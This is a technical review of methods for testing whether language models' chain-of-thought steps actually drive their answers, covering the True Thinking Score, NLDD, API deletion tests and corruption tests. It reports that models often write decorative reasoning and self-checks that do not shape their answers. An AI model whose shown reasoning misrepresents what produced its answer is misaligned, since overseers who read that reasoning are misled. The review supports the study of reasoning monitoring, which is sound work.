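The 2023 tests can show that a model depends on its chain of thought as a whole, but they show little about which steps it depends on. Counting changed answers is also a poor way to test a single step, because altering one sentence out of fifty will seldom change the answer. Two newer methods alter one step at a time and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Zhao and colleagues introduced the True Thinking Score, which uses probabilities, in October 2025. Ye, Wong and colleagues proposed Normalized Logit Difference Decay, which uses logits, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

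### How the True Thinking Score works

Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. To alter a step, they raise or lower its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 at random, so that "42 + 60 = 102" might become "43 + 58 = 105". Because the sentence keeps its length and wording, they attribute any change in confidence to how the model treats the sentence's content. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it.

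They then force an answer immediately after that step and record the probability of $y^*$, the model's answer after its full chain, which need not be correct. They measure this probability with the step original or altered and with the context (the steps before it) intact or perturbed, which gives four measurements. To perturb the context, they add offsets to the numbers in those earlier steps too, but leave the question unchanged.

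An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why they use two contexts. The problem asks for the distance between the centres of the circumscribed and inscribed circles of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. A chain might work out the two radii, $R = 65/8$ and $r = 4$, and put them into Euler's relation, $OI^2 = R(R-2r)$, which gives $\sqrt{65}/8$. The model needs both steps, so an error in either one should lower the probability of the answer. They call this an "and" case. Another chain might use Euler's relation and then check the result with coordinates. This is an "or" case, because either route can give the answer alone, and altering one while the other is intact may not change the answer's probability. But if the first route is damaged, an intact check should raise the probability of the original answer.

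The score borrows the average treatment effect from statistics, which is the difference in an outcome with and without some treatment. The treatment here is leaving the step unaltered. Its effect in the intact context measures necessity, its effect in the perturbed context measures sufficiency, and the score is the mean of their absolute values:

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid q, C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid q, C', s) - P(y^* \mid q, C', s')\big|\Big)$$

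It runs from 0 to 1. Because it uses absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards that answer.

The last line of the crates-and-packs bill is 42 + 60 = 102. In the intact context, the probability of 102 might be 0.95 with the original line and 0.93 with the altered one, since the model can add 42 and 60 again. In the perturbed context, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.20. The two effects are 0.02 and 0.40, and the score is their average, 0.21. A necessity test alone would have given the line a score of 0.02.

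A line that only repeats the question, such as "there are 3 crates at 14 each", might give a probability of 0.95 with either version in the intact context, and 0.300 and 0.296 in the perturbed context. Its score would be $(0 + 0.004)/2 = 0.002$. Zhao and colleagues treat scores below 0.005 as near zero, so this line would count as decorative.

### Few steps have a large effect

The first tests used three small reasoning models. One was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its reasoning steps on AIME problems had a mean score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

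Almost all the measured influence therefore comes from a few steps. The 2.3% contribute at least 0.016 to the mean ($0.023 \times 0.7$), and the other 4.1% contribute at least 0.012. Together they contribute at least 0.028 of the roughly 0.03 mean.

High-scoring steps were mixed with decorative ones throughout the chains, although later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that calling a whole chain either genuine computation or rationalization is too coarse. The low-scoring steps include explicit calculations as well as restatements and set-up. The current version of the paper extends the work to eight newer models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, including Qwen3.6-35B, Nemotron3-Super-120B and Kimi-K2.6.

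The AI company Thinking Machines has published a replication, *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, which covers 50 MATH-500 problems for each of three models:

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per problem | 31.7 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| Mean score | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.144 |
| Steps scoring 0.7 or more | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Decorative steps (0.005 or less) | 59.3% | 55.1% | 35.1% |
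| Decorative self-checks | 56.5% | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| Problems answered correctly | 58% | 60% | 70% |

The long tail clearly replicates. The shares of decorative steps are less secure, because Thinking Machines measured the probability of the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. When a model fails a problem, the correct answer is usually improbable both before and after an edit, so every step in that chain scores close to zero. Thinking Machines did see near-zero scores throughout the failed problems, and took them as a sign that the model never found a workable approach. But the models failed between 30% and 42% of the problems. Those chains could supply a large part of the decorative steps, and some of the apparent advantage of DeepSeek-V3.1, which failed least. (The accuracies are low for these models, perhaps because the replication stops a chain at 4,096 tokens by default.)

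Zhao and colleagues also found that scores on AIME are similar to scores on easier mathematics, and conclude that harder problems do not necessarily make reasoning more faithful. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, seem to contradict this. They had small Qwen3 models rewrite the rest of their reasoning many times from each step, and found that almost all AIME responses had at least one step that mattered, while fewer responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did. The two findings could both be right, because Du, Hoyle and colleagues counted responses while Zhao and colleagues counted steps. A hard problem leads to a longer chain, which can easily contain one decisive step and many that don't matter.

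### Self-checks

Reasoning models often write self-checks such as "Wait, let me re-evaluate". Developers value these checks, and it would be worrying if the models did not use them. Zhao and colleagues found that about 12% of Qwen-2.5's self-checks and 21% of Nemotron-1.5B's scored below 0.005.

In one example, the model has to find the side length of an octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It gets $10\sqrt{2} - 10 \approx 4.142$ and rounds to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", recalculates using $\sqrt{2}$ to eight decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

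That isn't surprising for a check that confirms a correct result. More troublingly, Zhao and colleagues could get a wrong answer by altering the steps before a decorative self-check while leaving the check itself correct. The model followed the altered steps even though the correct working was also in its context. But they chose these checks for their low scores, and a low sufficiency effect already means that the check can do little to restore the answer. The finding shows that such checks exist, while the 12% and 21% figures better indicate how common they are.

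Another example is a self-check by Nemotron3-Nano on a problem where the model's answer was $\cot x$. Altering the check changed the answer's probability by $6.4 \times 10^{-12}$ in the intact context and $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ in the perturbed one. If the software used ordinary single precision, two probabilities near 1 could hardly differ by so little, because neighbouring numbers there are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. In that case, the probability of $\cot x$ was probably close to zero in all four measurements, and the check may have scored low because the model was unlikely to give that answer under the forced-answer prompt, whatever the check contained.

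How a study divides the text into steps also affects its results. Thinking Machines found that between 36% and 57% of self-checks were decorative, far more than the 12% to 21% in the original study, and suggests that its way of splitting the text may be responsible. It started a new step at words like "Wait" and "So", which can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the recalculation that follows and leave a step with nothing in it for the model to use.

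Most self-checks happen partway through a solution. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes global verification, where a model reviews a finished solution, from local verification, where it catches a possible error midway and repairs it within a few steps. Global checks mostly restated the first answer, whether or not it was right. Local checks were about three times as frequent (19.1 per chain against 6.1), and the corrected statements were more likely than the originals to be right and to contribute to the correct final answer. The paper traced which statements build on which without altering any text, but its results suggest that the octagon example is a poor model for self-checks in general.

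### Pruning the low-scoring steps

If low-scoring steps do nothing, deleting them should not change the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), removing half of the steps barely reduces a model's performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the score's four creators, told the magazine that people who review chains of thought should be careful because "they may not be linked to the final output".

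Pruning many low-scoring steps at once can reveal redundancy that single-step scores miss. Two steps that back each other up will both score low, because one remains when the other is altered, but the model may lose the answer without both. If the model still gives the same answer after pruning, at least the removed steps did not all score low because of this redundancy.

However, a model that can answer from a pruned chain may have needed the deleted steps to write the ones that remain. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on shortening chains, arguing that the existence of a shorter route to the answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the longer one.

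The remaining text can also preserve what a deleted step contributed, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*. The model can easily do without a line that gives 42 if a later line uses the 42. They tested pruning on 50 correct chains from a 7-billion-parameter model, always hiding the step with the final answer so that the model could not copy it. They scored steps by editing the model's weights instead of the text. Pruning by these scores preserved accuracy better than pruning by the attention a step received or by its entropy (how uncertain the model was while writing it). They then used their scores in training, and the trained models wrote up to 62% less while their average accuracy rose. This is better evidence of unnecessary text than pruning a finished chain, because the trained model has to produce the shorter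 chain itself. But the training also penalized length directly and changed the model, so it can't show which steps the original model was using.

### Other reasons for a low score

The biggest weakness of the True Thinking Score, as a way of counting decorative steps, is that it measures the model's confidence in the answer immediately after the step. Twenty sentences into a two-hundred-sentence AIME solution, a model usually can't give the answer. Suppose it assigns the answer a probability of 0.001 at that point. No edit to the step can lower that probability by more than 0.001, and if the altered version leaves the answer equally improbable, the step will score below the threshold. This could happen even to the step that introduces the equation on which the whole solution depends, because that step matters for the reasoning it leads to, which the test leaves out.

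Even if none of the reasoning were decorative, this floor would produce the reported low scores on AIME, the higher scores later in the chain, and the rise just before the answer that Thinking Machines observed. Li, Bai and colleagues raise the same objection to judging a step by progress towards the right answer, which they say may undervalue preparatory steps.

Like early answering, this test has a ceiling effect on easy problems. If the model can answer from the question alone, the probability may stay near 1 in all four measurements. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of corruption tests, calls this the question-solvability confound and defines it by comparing accuracy with the chain to accuracy on the question alone. The perturbed context does not remove the confound, because the question in it still has the right numbers.

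The test also covers only two of many possible contexts. Suppose the bill runs "3 × 14 = 42", "5 × 12 = 60", "checking the crates again, 3 × 14 = 42", and we test the third line. In the intact context, it is redundant because the first line already gives 42. In the perturbed context, the 60 is wrong too, so an intact 42 may not be enough to get to 102. The line can score close to zero in both contexts, although it could correct the answer if only the first line were wrong, which is the purpose of a check. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss some causal pathways and call it a probe for representative steps, not a definitive oracle.

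The 0.005 threshold for calling a step decorative has no principled basis. One of Zhao and colleagues' own results supports a higher one. When they used the scores to find a "TrueThinking" direction for steering the model's hidden states, steps scoring below 0.03 were about as useless as steps scoring zero. Du and colleagues, who use a different measure, call a step consequential only if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1. Raising the threshold can only increase the count of decorative steps, and in a long-tailed distribution it may increase it a lot. The finding that few steps have a large effect holds either way, but a figure like 59% depends on the threshold.

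Noise also complicates the choice, because an edit can raise or lower the probability for reasons unrelated to the step's role. The score uses absolute values, so these changes don't cancel, and a step with no real function can score above 0.005.

The test alters only numbers, and a fixed offset changes a 2 far more drastically than it changes 4,142. The offset also often makes a calculation obviously false. Thinking Machines gives the example of "(33 + 19 + 14) - (6 + 4 + 2) + 0", which became "(30 + 16 + 17) - (5 + 2 + 0) + -2". A model that recognizes such a line as garbled may recalculate internally, and the step then scores low even if the model would have relied on the original.

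The method deletes steps without numbers instead of altering them, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those of other steps. The context edits also change only numbers, so a chain made up mostly of words has nearly the same context in both conditions, and the sufficiency test then just repeats the necessity test.

For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 write subtle distortions instead, and the scores again had a long tail. But in one of their examples, the question is where to find magazines alongside other printed works, and the edit changes "bookstores" to "train stations", another of the five options. If the model then answers "train stations", it may simply be picking the option it has just read.

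### Normalized Logit Difference Decay

Probabilities near 1 are insensitive. If the right token's logit is 10 above that of its only serious rival, its probability is about 0.99995, and if the gap shrinks to 6, the probability is still 0.998. Ye and colleagues therefore work with the gap itself. They take the highest logit among the tokens that would begin a correct answer, subtract the highest logit among all other tokens, and divide by a constant $S$:

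$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{\max_{\text{correct}} \ell - \max_{\text{other}} \ell}{S}$$

$S$ measures how widely a model's logits usually spread. It is the standard deviation of the logits across the vocabulary, averaged over a set of unaltered chains. The score, NLDD for short, is the percentage of the gap that disappears when a step is corrupt:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

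If the right token leads by 6 with the clean chain and by 1 with the corrupt one, the score is $(6-1)/6 \times 100 \approx 83$. A score of 0 means that the corruption did not change the lead, and a score above 100 means that a wrong token now leads. If the lead grows from 6 to 9, the score is −50, and the corruption has made the model more confident in the right answer.

The researchers used three tasks with 100 chains of thought each. In Dyck-n, the model reads a string of nested brackets and gives the next closing bracket. PrOntoQA requires deductions about invented creatures ("every wumpus is a zumpus"), and GSM8K consists of math word problems. The researchers corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" or "every wumpus" to "no wumpus", and deleted all the later steps.

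Unusual wording could change a model's confidence regardless of what the text says about the problem, so corrupted versions were kept only if they resembled the original. Their length could differ by at most two tokens, and their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to the model, could be at most 1.5 times the original on GSM8K and 3.5 times on the other two tasks. The 3.5 limit is loose, and probably has to be, because a statement like "no wumpus is a zumpus" contradicts the text before it.

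The mean scores, with accuracy in brackets, were:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n | 3.0 (64.4%) | 9.5 (47.2%) | 12.5 (0.0%) |
| PrOntoQA | 20.6 (100%) | 84.3 (100%) | −52.5 (99%) |
| GSM8K | 96.7 (100%) | 96.1 (100%) | 61.5 (100%) |

Ye and colleagues divide these into a "faithful regime", where scores are positive and the answer depends on the chain, and an "anti-faithful regime", which contains only Gemma on PrOntoQA. They conclude that Gemma already has the answer and that the chain hinders it. (Their discussion swaps the PrOntoQA scores of Llama and DeepSeek, but both of their tables match the figures here.)

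Another possible explanation is that the model did read the altered line. The right answer to the paper's sample PrOntoQA problem is False, and changing "every" to "no" could push a model towards False, increasing its lead for the right answer. A negative score would then show that the text affected the model, but in the opposite direction from the one intended. Deciding between the explanations would require scoring problems with True answers separately from those with False answers.

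It is also unclear which cases Gemma's score of 12.5 on Dyck-n could describe, because Ye and colleagues count only cases where the model gets the clean problem right, and Gemma's accuracy was 0%. On GSM8K, they compare only the first token of the answer. If a model splits numbers into digits, 18 and 16 start with the same token, so this comparison cannot distinguish them.

### The normalizing constant cancels

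Ye and colleagues present $S$ as the part of the method that makes different models comparable. But $S$ is the same number in the clean and corrupt terms. Writing $m$ for the raw gap between logits:

$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}}/S - m_{\text{corrupt}}/S}{|m_{\text{clean}}|/S} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

So $S$ has no effect on any NLDD score. (It could only influence which cases they exclude for having a clean gap of almost exactly zero, and they say that such exclusions were negligible.)

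Results are comparable across models only to the extent that dividing by the clean gap corrects for differences in logit scale. The division works when one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, but it doesn't fully correct for Gemma-2, which caps its logits and so compresses extreme values more than moderate ones. Ye and colleagues list the assumption of proportional scaling among their limitations.

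Dividing by the clean gap can also exaggerate small changes. If the right token leads by only 0.1 and the corruption increases the lead to 0.6, the score is −500, even though the lead has barely changed. A few such cases can dominate an average. This probably didn't happen with Gemma on PrOntoQA, where the 95% confidence interval is fairly narrow, from −58 to −47. The GSM8K averages are much less certain, with an interval from 69 to 122 for Llama.

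### The reasoning horizon

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, beyond which further steps have little or even a negative effect. If this is a general property of chains of thought, a developer could save the last 15% to 30% of the tokens, and a monitor could pay less attention to them. The horizon is the position where corruption has the largest average effect, leaving out the first step:

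$$k^* = \arg\max_{k>1}\ \overline{\mathrm{NLDD}}(k)$$

Their table puts it at these positions:

| Task (steps in the chain) | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8) | 6 (75%) | 5 (62.5%) | 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n (12) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (16) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

The average is 82%, but only three of the nine values lie between 70% and 85%. Ye and colleagues get about 85% for GSM8K by counting step 5 out of 6, but the table lists eight steps for these chains.

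The horizon $k^*$ is the step with the highest average score, so by definition no later step scores higher. The claim of a horizon therefore needs a steep fall after $k^*$. Ye and colleagues offer some support by reporting that a second criterion, the steepest decline, agrees with the peak to within one step. But for Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the peak is the last step, so no decline can follow it. For Gemma on PrOntoQA, the scores are −22.9 at the horizon and as low as −120.2 after it, which means the peak is the step where corruption helped the model least.

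Truncation makes the positions even harder to compare. Corrupting the second step removes nearly all of the chain's content, because every later step is cut, while corrupting the last step removes no other steps. Ye and colleagues accept that a low score may mean the model relies little on step $k$, or that the steps before it were already enough. The natural control is to cut the chain at the same place but leave the last remaining step correct. If missing text were the main cause of the damage, scores should be highest at early positions, but they peak late. Perhaps this is because the corrupted step is always the last thing the model reads, and late in a chain that step often contains the answer or something close to it, which the model can copy.

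Jia and Mu found a related problem when they let models continue after an error. Models followed early errors more often than late ones overall, but among chains with three or four steps left, they followed 29.4% of early errors, 23.1% of middle ones and 30.6% of late ones. Late errors with that many steps left came disproportionately from tasks where models follow errors more often anyway, so an apparent effect of an error's position can be due to the task.

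Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, find a much earlier turning point with a cleaner design. They consider edited text too noisy because the result depends on how the model interprets the edit. Instead, they use early answering and look for the largest jump in confidence from one sentence to the next. They avoid the ceiling problem by excluding chains where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where the chain added less than 0.5 to its confidence. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, so no single percentage fits both models. Like the reasoning horizon, this boundary is a maximum by definition. But it marks a real break in gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, where the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

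Scalena and colleagues also added random offsets of up to 5 to some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered the same share after it. With half of the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs. The answer was more likely to survive changes to the later steps partly because the model still had an intact first part in that condition, whereas in the other it had only the damaged first part. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer. That fits the result at 20%, but altering half of the numbers in the later steps changed more than a quarter of the answers, even though the model still had all the reasoning that had led it to the original answer.

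## Deleting or corrupting single steps in closed commercial models

Computing the True Thinking Score or NLDD requires a model's probabilities or logits, and the ability to stop its reasoning partway and force an answer. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow both. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026, revised April 2026) proposes a test that only requires sending a model text and reading its reply, at one or two dollars per model and task. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write reasoning they don't use, and that a few models trained by reinforcement learning are the exception. The first conclusion is partly right, at least for the visible text. The second probably comes from replies that the test failed to parse.

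### The deletion test

The model first works through a question in several steps and answers it. A program splits the reply into sentences and discards those under 15 characters. Each later request shows the model the question again, together with some of the sentences:

- all but one, which gives necessity (the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer);
- one alone, which gives sufficiency (the share of sentences that bring back the original answer);
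- all of them in a random order, three times.

A chain of six sentences therefore takes 15 requests. Basu and Chakraborty combine the first two measures into a score they call Step-Level Reasoning Capacity:

$$\mathrm{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If two of the six sentences each change the answer when removed, and one sentence alone recovers it, the score is $0.33 \times 0.83 = 0.28$. A score near 1 means that the model needs every sentence and that no single sentence is enough.

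High sufficiency lowers this score but raises the True Thinking Score. Zhao and colleagues measure what a step adds by comparing it with an altered version of itself. Basu and Chakraborty don't make this comparison. Their model sees the question along with one sentence, and if it can solve the problem again from the question, the sentence will look sufficient whatever it contains, so their sufficiency measure is closer to a question-only control.

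Low necessity is also easy to get, because the remaining steps can still contain the answer. For example, if we delete "3 × 14 = 42" from the bill for crates and packs, the last line still gives the total of 102.

The 16 models answered questions from up to six sets: SST-2, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, ARC Challenge, AG News (sorting news stories into four topics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Most pairings of a model and a task had several hundred examples. These are some of the results for film-review sentiment and grade-school mathematics, with necessity and sufficiency in percent:

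| Model | SST-2 necessity | SST-2 sufficiency | SST-2 score | GSM8K necessity | GSM8K sufficiency | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.000 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 0.013 | 4.8 | 88.7 | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 0.034 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 0.001 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 0.146 | 28.4 | 70.5 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 35.6 | 40.0 | 0.214 | 92.5 | 6.7 | 0.863 |
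| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 0.869 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 0.860 |

The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude are believable. Few people would expect a current model to need written reasoning to tell whether a film review is favourable. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence from Claude's reasoning changed its answer 1.7% of the time.

### Three modes

A low necessity score doesn't show whether the chain as a whole was useful, so Basu and Chakraborty also asked for answers without reasoning, using 100 examples for each pairing of model and task. They sorted 22 pairings into three modes. In the seven "genuine reasoning" pairings, the chain raises accuracy by more than 20 points and necessity is above 20%. MiniMax on sentiment, for example, has a gain of 69 points and a necessity of 37%. In the six "scaffolding" pairings, the chain raises accuracy but necessity is low. Kimi on GSM8K is the most extreme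 of these, with a gain of 94 points and a necessity of 1%. In the other nine, called "decoration", neither figure passes its threshold. No pairing had single steps that mattered in a chain that didn't help, which they take as support for the scheme.

Basu and Chakraborty interpret scaffolding to mean that the structure of the chain helps while its content is interchangeable, but their test can't establish that. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points from its reasoning on GSM8K and had a necessity of about 4%, as we'd expect from a chain of real calculations that ends by stating its result. They argue that redundancy doesn't explain the lowest scores, but their argument concerns independent routes to an answer, and a model can copy a stated total without one. To show that the content is interchangeable, they would have to replace all of it and find that accuracy stays about the same.

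The modes also depend on the wording of the prompt. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to break down the sentiment indicators one at a time raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, just over the study's threshold, but lowered accuracy from 95% to 76%. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary produced more sentences but hardly changed necessity (14.1% to 15.4%).

To find out whether the task itself affects necessity, they wrote 400 artificial examples of four kinds and gave them to four models. Some reviews had one clear cue, and others had conflicting cues, such as terrible acting with a beautiful story. Necessity, in percent, was:

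| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Conflicting cues | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Three independent features | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Arithmetic with three or four operations | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflicting cues, rather than sequential calculation, lead models to reason when their chain of thought is otherwise decorative. This holds for DeepSeek and Claude, but for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, conflicting cues ranked third out of four.

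Even for DeepSeek and Claude, the effect could come from unstable answers. A review that praises the story and condemns the acting has no clear label, so almost any change to the prompt could change the answer. Repeating the request with every sentence kept but the wording slightly changed would show how often the answer changes when nothing is removed. If it changed in 25% of cases, instability would explain most of the effect.

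MiniMax's results are much stranger. Removing a sentence from its reasoning about a review with one obvious cue changed its answer every time, even though the model could still read the review.

### Replies that may have gone missing

SST-2 has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would return its original answer about half the time. When o4-mini received the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it returned its original answer 1.6% of the time. Most of its replies probably contained no readable answer, since it is much less likely that the model reversed its answer in more than 98% of cases.

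The shuffling results support the same conclusion. Shuffling keeps every sentence, and order should hardly matter for a film review. Yet shuffling changed o4-mini's answer 91% of the time, slightly more often than deleting a sentence did.

Missing replies would inflate the score through both of its factors. Suppose a model ignores the reasoning and answers every request correctly from the question, but a share $u$ of its replies come back blank. The formula counts any reply that differs from the original answer as a change, and Basu and Chakraborty give no separate rule for blanks. Necessity is then $u$, sufficiency is $1-u$, and

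$$\mathrm{SLRC} = u \times (1-(1-u)) = u^2$$

With 93% of replies blank, a model that did not use its reasoning would score 0.86, about the same as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K.

This account also makes a prediction that we can check against the published figures. If the model isn't using the text, it should return its original answer equally often whether it sees one sentence or all but one. For the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on GSM8K, the two rates are 6.7% and 7.5%. For MiniMax they are 70.5% and 71.6%, and for Nemotron-Ultra, another high scorer, 11.1% and 11.3%. A model that really relied on a chain of calculations should do much better with nearly all of it than with a single line. The non-reasoning version of Grok does show that pattern, with 40.1% and 93.5%, and it scores 0.039. (The prediction fits o4-mini less well, at 1.7% and 12.5%.)

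The same problem probably affects the accuracies measured without reasoning. Kimi got 3% on sentiment and 2% on GSM8K when asked for only the answer. Basu and Chakraborty saw that this might be a formatting problem, so they tried three prompts: a plain request, one that specified the output format, and a system message demanding a single word. Kimi scored 0% on both tasks with all three, and MiniMax scored 0% or 1% on sentiment. They conclude that these models cannot answer correctly without reasoning.

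But a model that couldn't do the task would guess, and would be right about half the time on sentiment. To be wrong on every review, it would have to recognize the right answer and give the opposite. The control rules out a problem with one format, but not one shared by all three, such as a token limit that the model reaches before it writes its answer. Basu and Chakraborty never state their token limits. If Kimi's direct answers were blank, its 94-point gain disappears, along with the best example of scaffolding.

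A program extracts the answers by taking the last word that matches a label for sentiment and the last number for GSM8K. Answer extraction had already gone wrong once, on AG News, where an early version looked for category names in a fixed order and picked up incidental uses of "world". This error put Claude's accuracy at 27% and its necessity at 73%, which made its steps appear to matter. After the correction, accuracy was 86% and necessity was 3.5%.

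Other models still have results like Claude's before the correction. Nemotron-Ultra has 26% accuracy and 73% necessity on MedQA, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 36% accuracy and 76% necessity on AG News. Basu and Chakraborty say Gemini really did reach the wrong conclusions, but they don't explain why such a capable model would fail to sort news stories that DeepSeek-V3.2 sorts with 81% accuracy.

They have kept the raw replies and offer them on request, so counting the blanks should be easy. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026), which changes the premises of logic problems to see which written steps change, handles such cases better. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reports 24 unreadable cases out of 1,084 and recalculates its main result with every unscored case counted as a failure.

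### Does reinforcement learning separate the groups?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this training the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. They put o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models in an "RL-trained" group and Grok's reasoning mode in a group of models that write thinking tokens without such training, but the developers' documents contradict this grouping.

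The two DeepSeek models are distilled versions of R1, smaller models trained to imitate its output. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for R1 and distillation for the smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the Qwen-based versions on about 800,000 samples instead of using reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) states that the distilled models received no reinforcement learning, though it studied smaller versions than the two tested here. They may have inherited habits that R1 learned through reinforcement learning without being trained that way themselves.

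Basu and Chakraborty class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, and it had a necessity of 0.3% on sentiment and 10.9% on GSM8K. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the model was trained with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. By Basu and Chakraborty's hypothesis, it should have been in the high-scoring group.

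Grok matters most because the paper presents it as proof that thinking tokens aren't enough. Its reasoning mode had a necessity of 1.4% on sentiment, against 7.2% for its non-reasoning mode. The paper says that the developer, xAI, had not disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning, and it classifies the model by its behaviour. This is circular, since the training is supposed to explain the behaviour. The claim about disclosure is also wrong. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using the company's 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning that refines the model's reasoning "at pretraining scale".

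The model tested was Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper relative of Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) also reports large-scale reinforcement learning, and says that the reasoning and non-reasoning modes share the same weights, with a system prompt to switch between them. Comparing the modes therefore can't show the effect of training, because both had the same training.

With these corrections, the models with documented reinforcement learning include one of the highest scorers and two of the lowest. The distilled DeepSeek models score highly without any reinforcement learning of their own. The claim therefore fails even if every score is accurate. Basu and Chakraborty also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

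Their "faithfulness paradox" is the claim that models with high scores are easier to talk into a wrong answer. It depends on the same doubtful scores, and the correlation behind it, 0.53 across 11 models, isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.09$).

### Requiring the model to follow the error

*Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (Saffarini, ICML 2026) defines decorative reasoning in a way that avoids some of these problems. An experimenter plants an error in a step of the model's own chain. The reasoning is decorative if the model keeps its answer even though it can repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand.

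In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Saffarini applied each of four corruptions to 30 problems per model, for 1,320 trials in total: an arithmetic error, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. The model had to commit to two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one that solved the problem from scratch.

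Suppose the first line of our bill becomes "3 × 14 = 47". Following the altered reasoning gives 107, while solving the problem from scratch gives 102. A model that answers 107 when asked to follow the text has read the altered line and can work out its consequence. If it still answers 102 without that instruction, we can't explain this by saying that it missed or misunderstood the error, or that the error didn't affect the result. A blank reply wouldn't qualify either, because the model has to give a particular answer. A test like this would have detected most of the problems with o4-mini.

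The requirement doesn't rule out silent self-correction. A model could follow the working to 107, recognize the error and answer 102, and its reasoning would still be decorative under Saffarini's definition.

About a fifth of trials met the definition of decorative. The pooled faithfulness rate was 56.1%, so roughly a quarter of trials were neither faithful nor decorative. In many of these, the model presumably couldn't follow the corrupted reasoning when asked.

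The newest large models had faithfulness rates of 67% to 69%, older ones 50% to 59%, and the smallest 35% to 42%. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models depending less on their reasoning. But the task requires a model to follow an argument it may know to be false and to keep the argument's answer separate from its own. Newer models are better at following awkward instructions, which could explain the trend without any change in how they use their reasoning. The rates are also rough, because with 120 trials per model, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about nine points, and more if the four corruptions of a problem tend to succeed or fail together.

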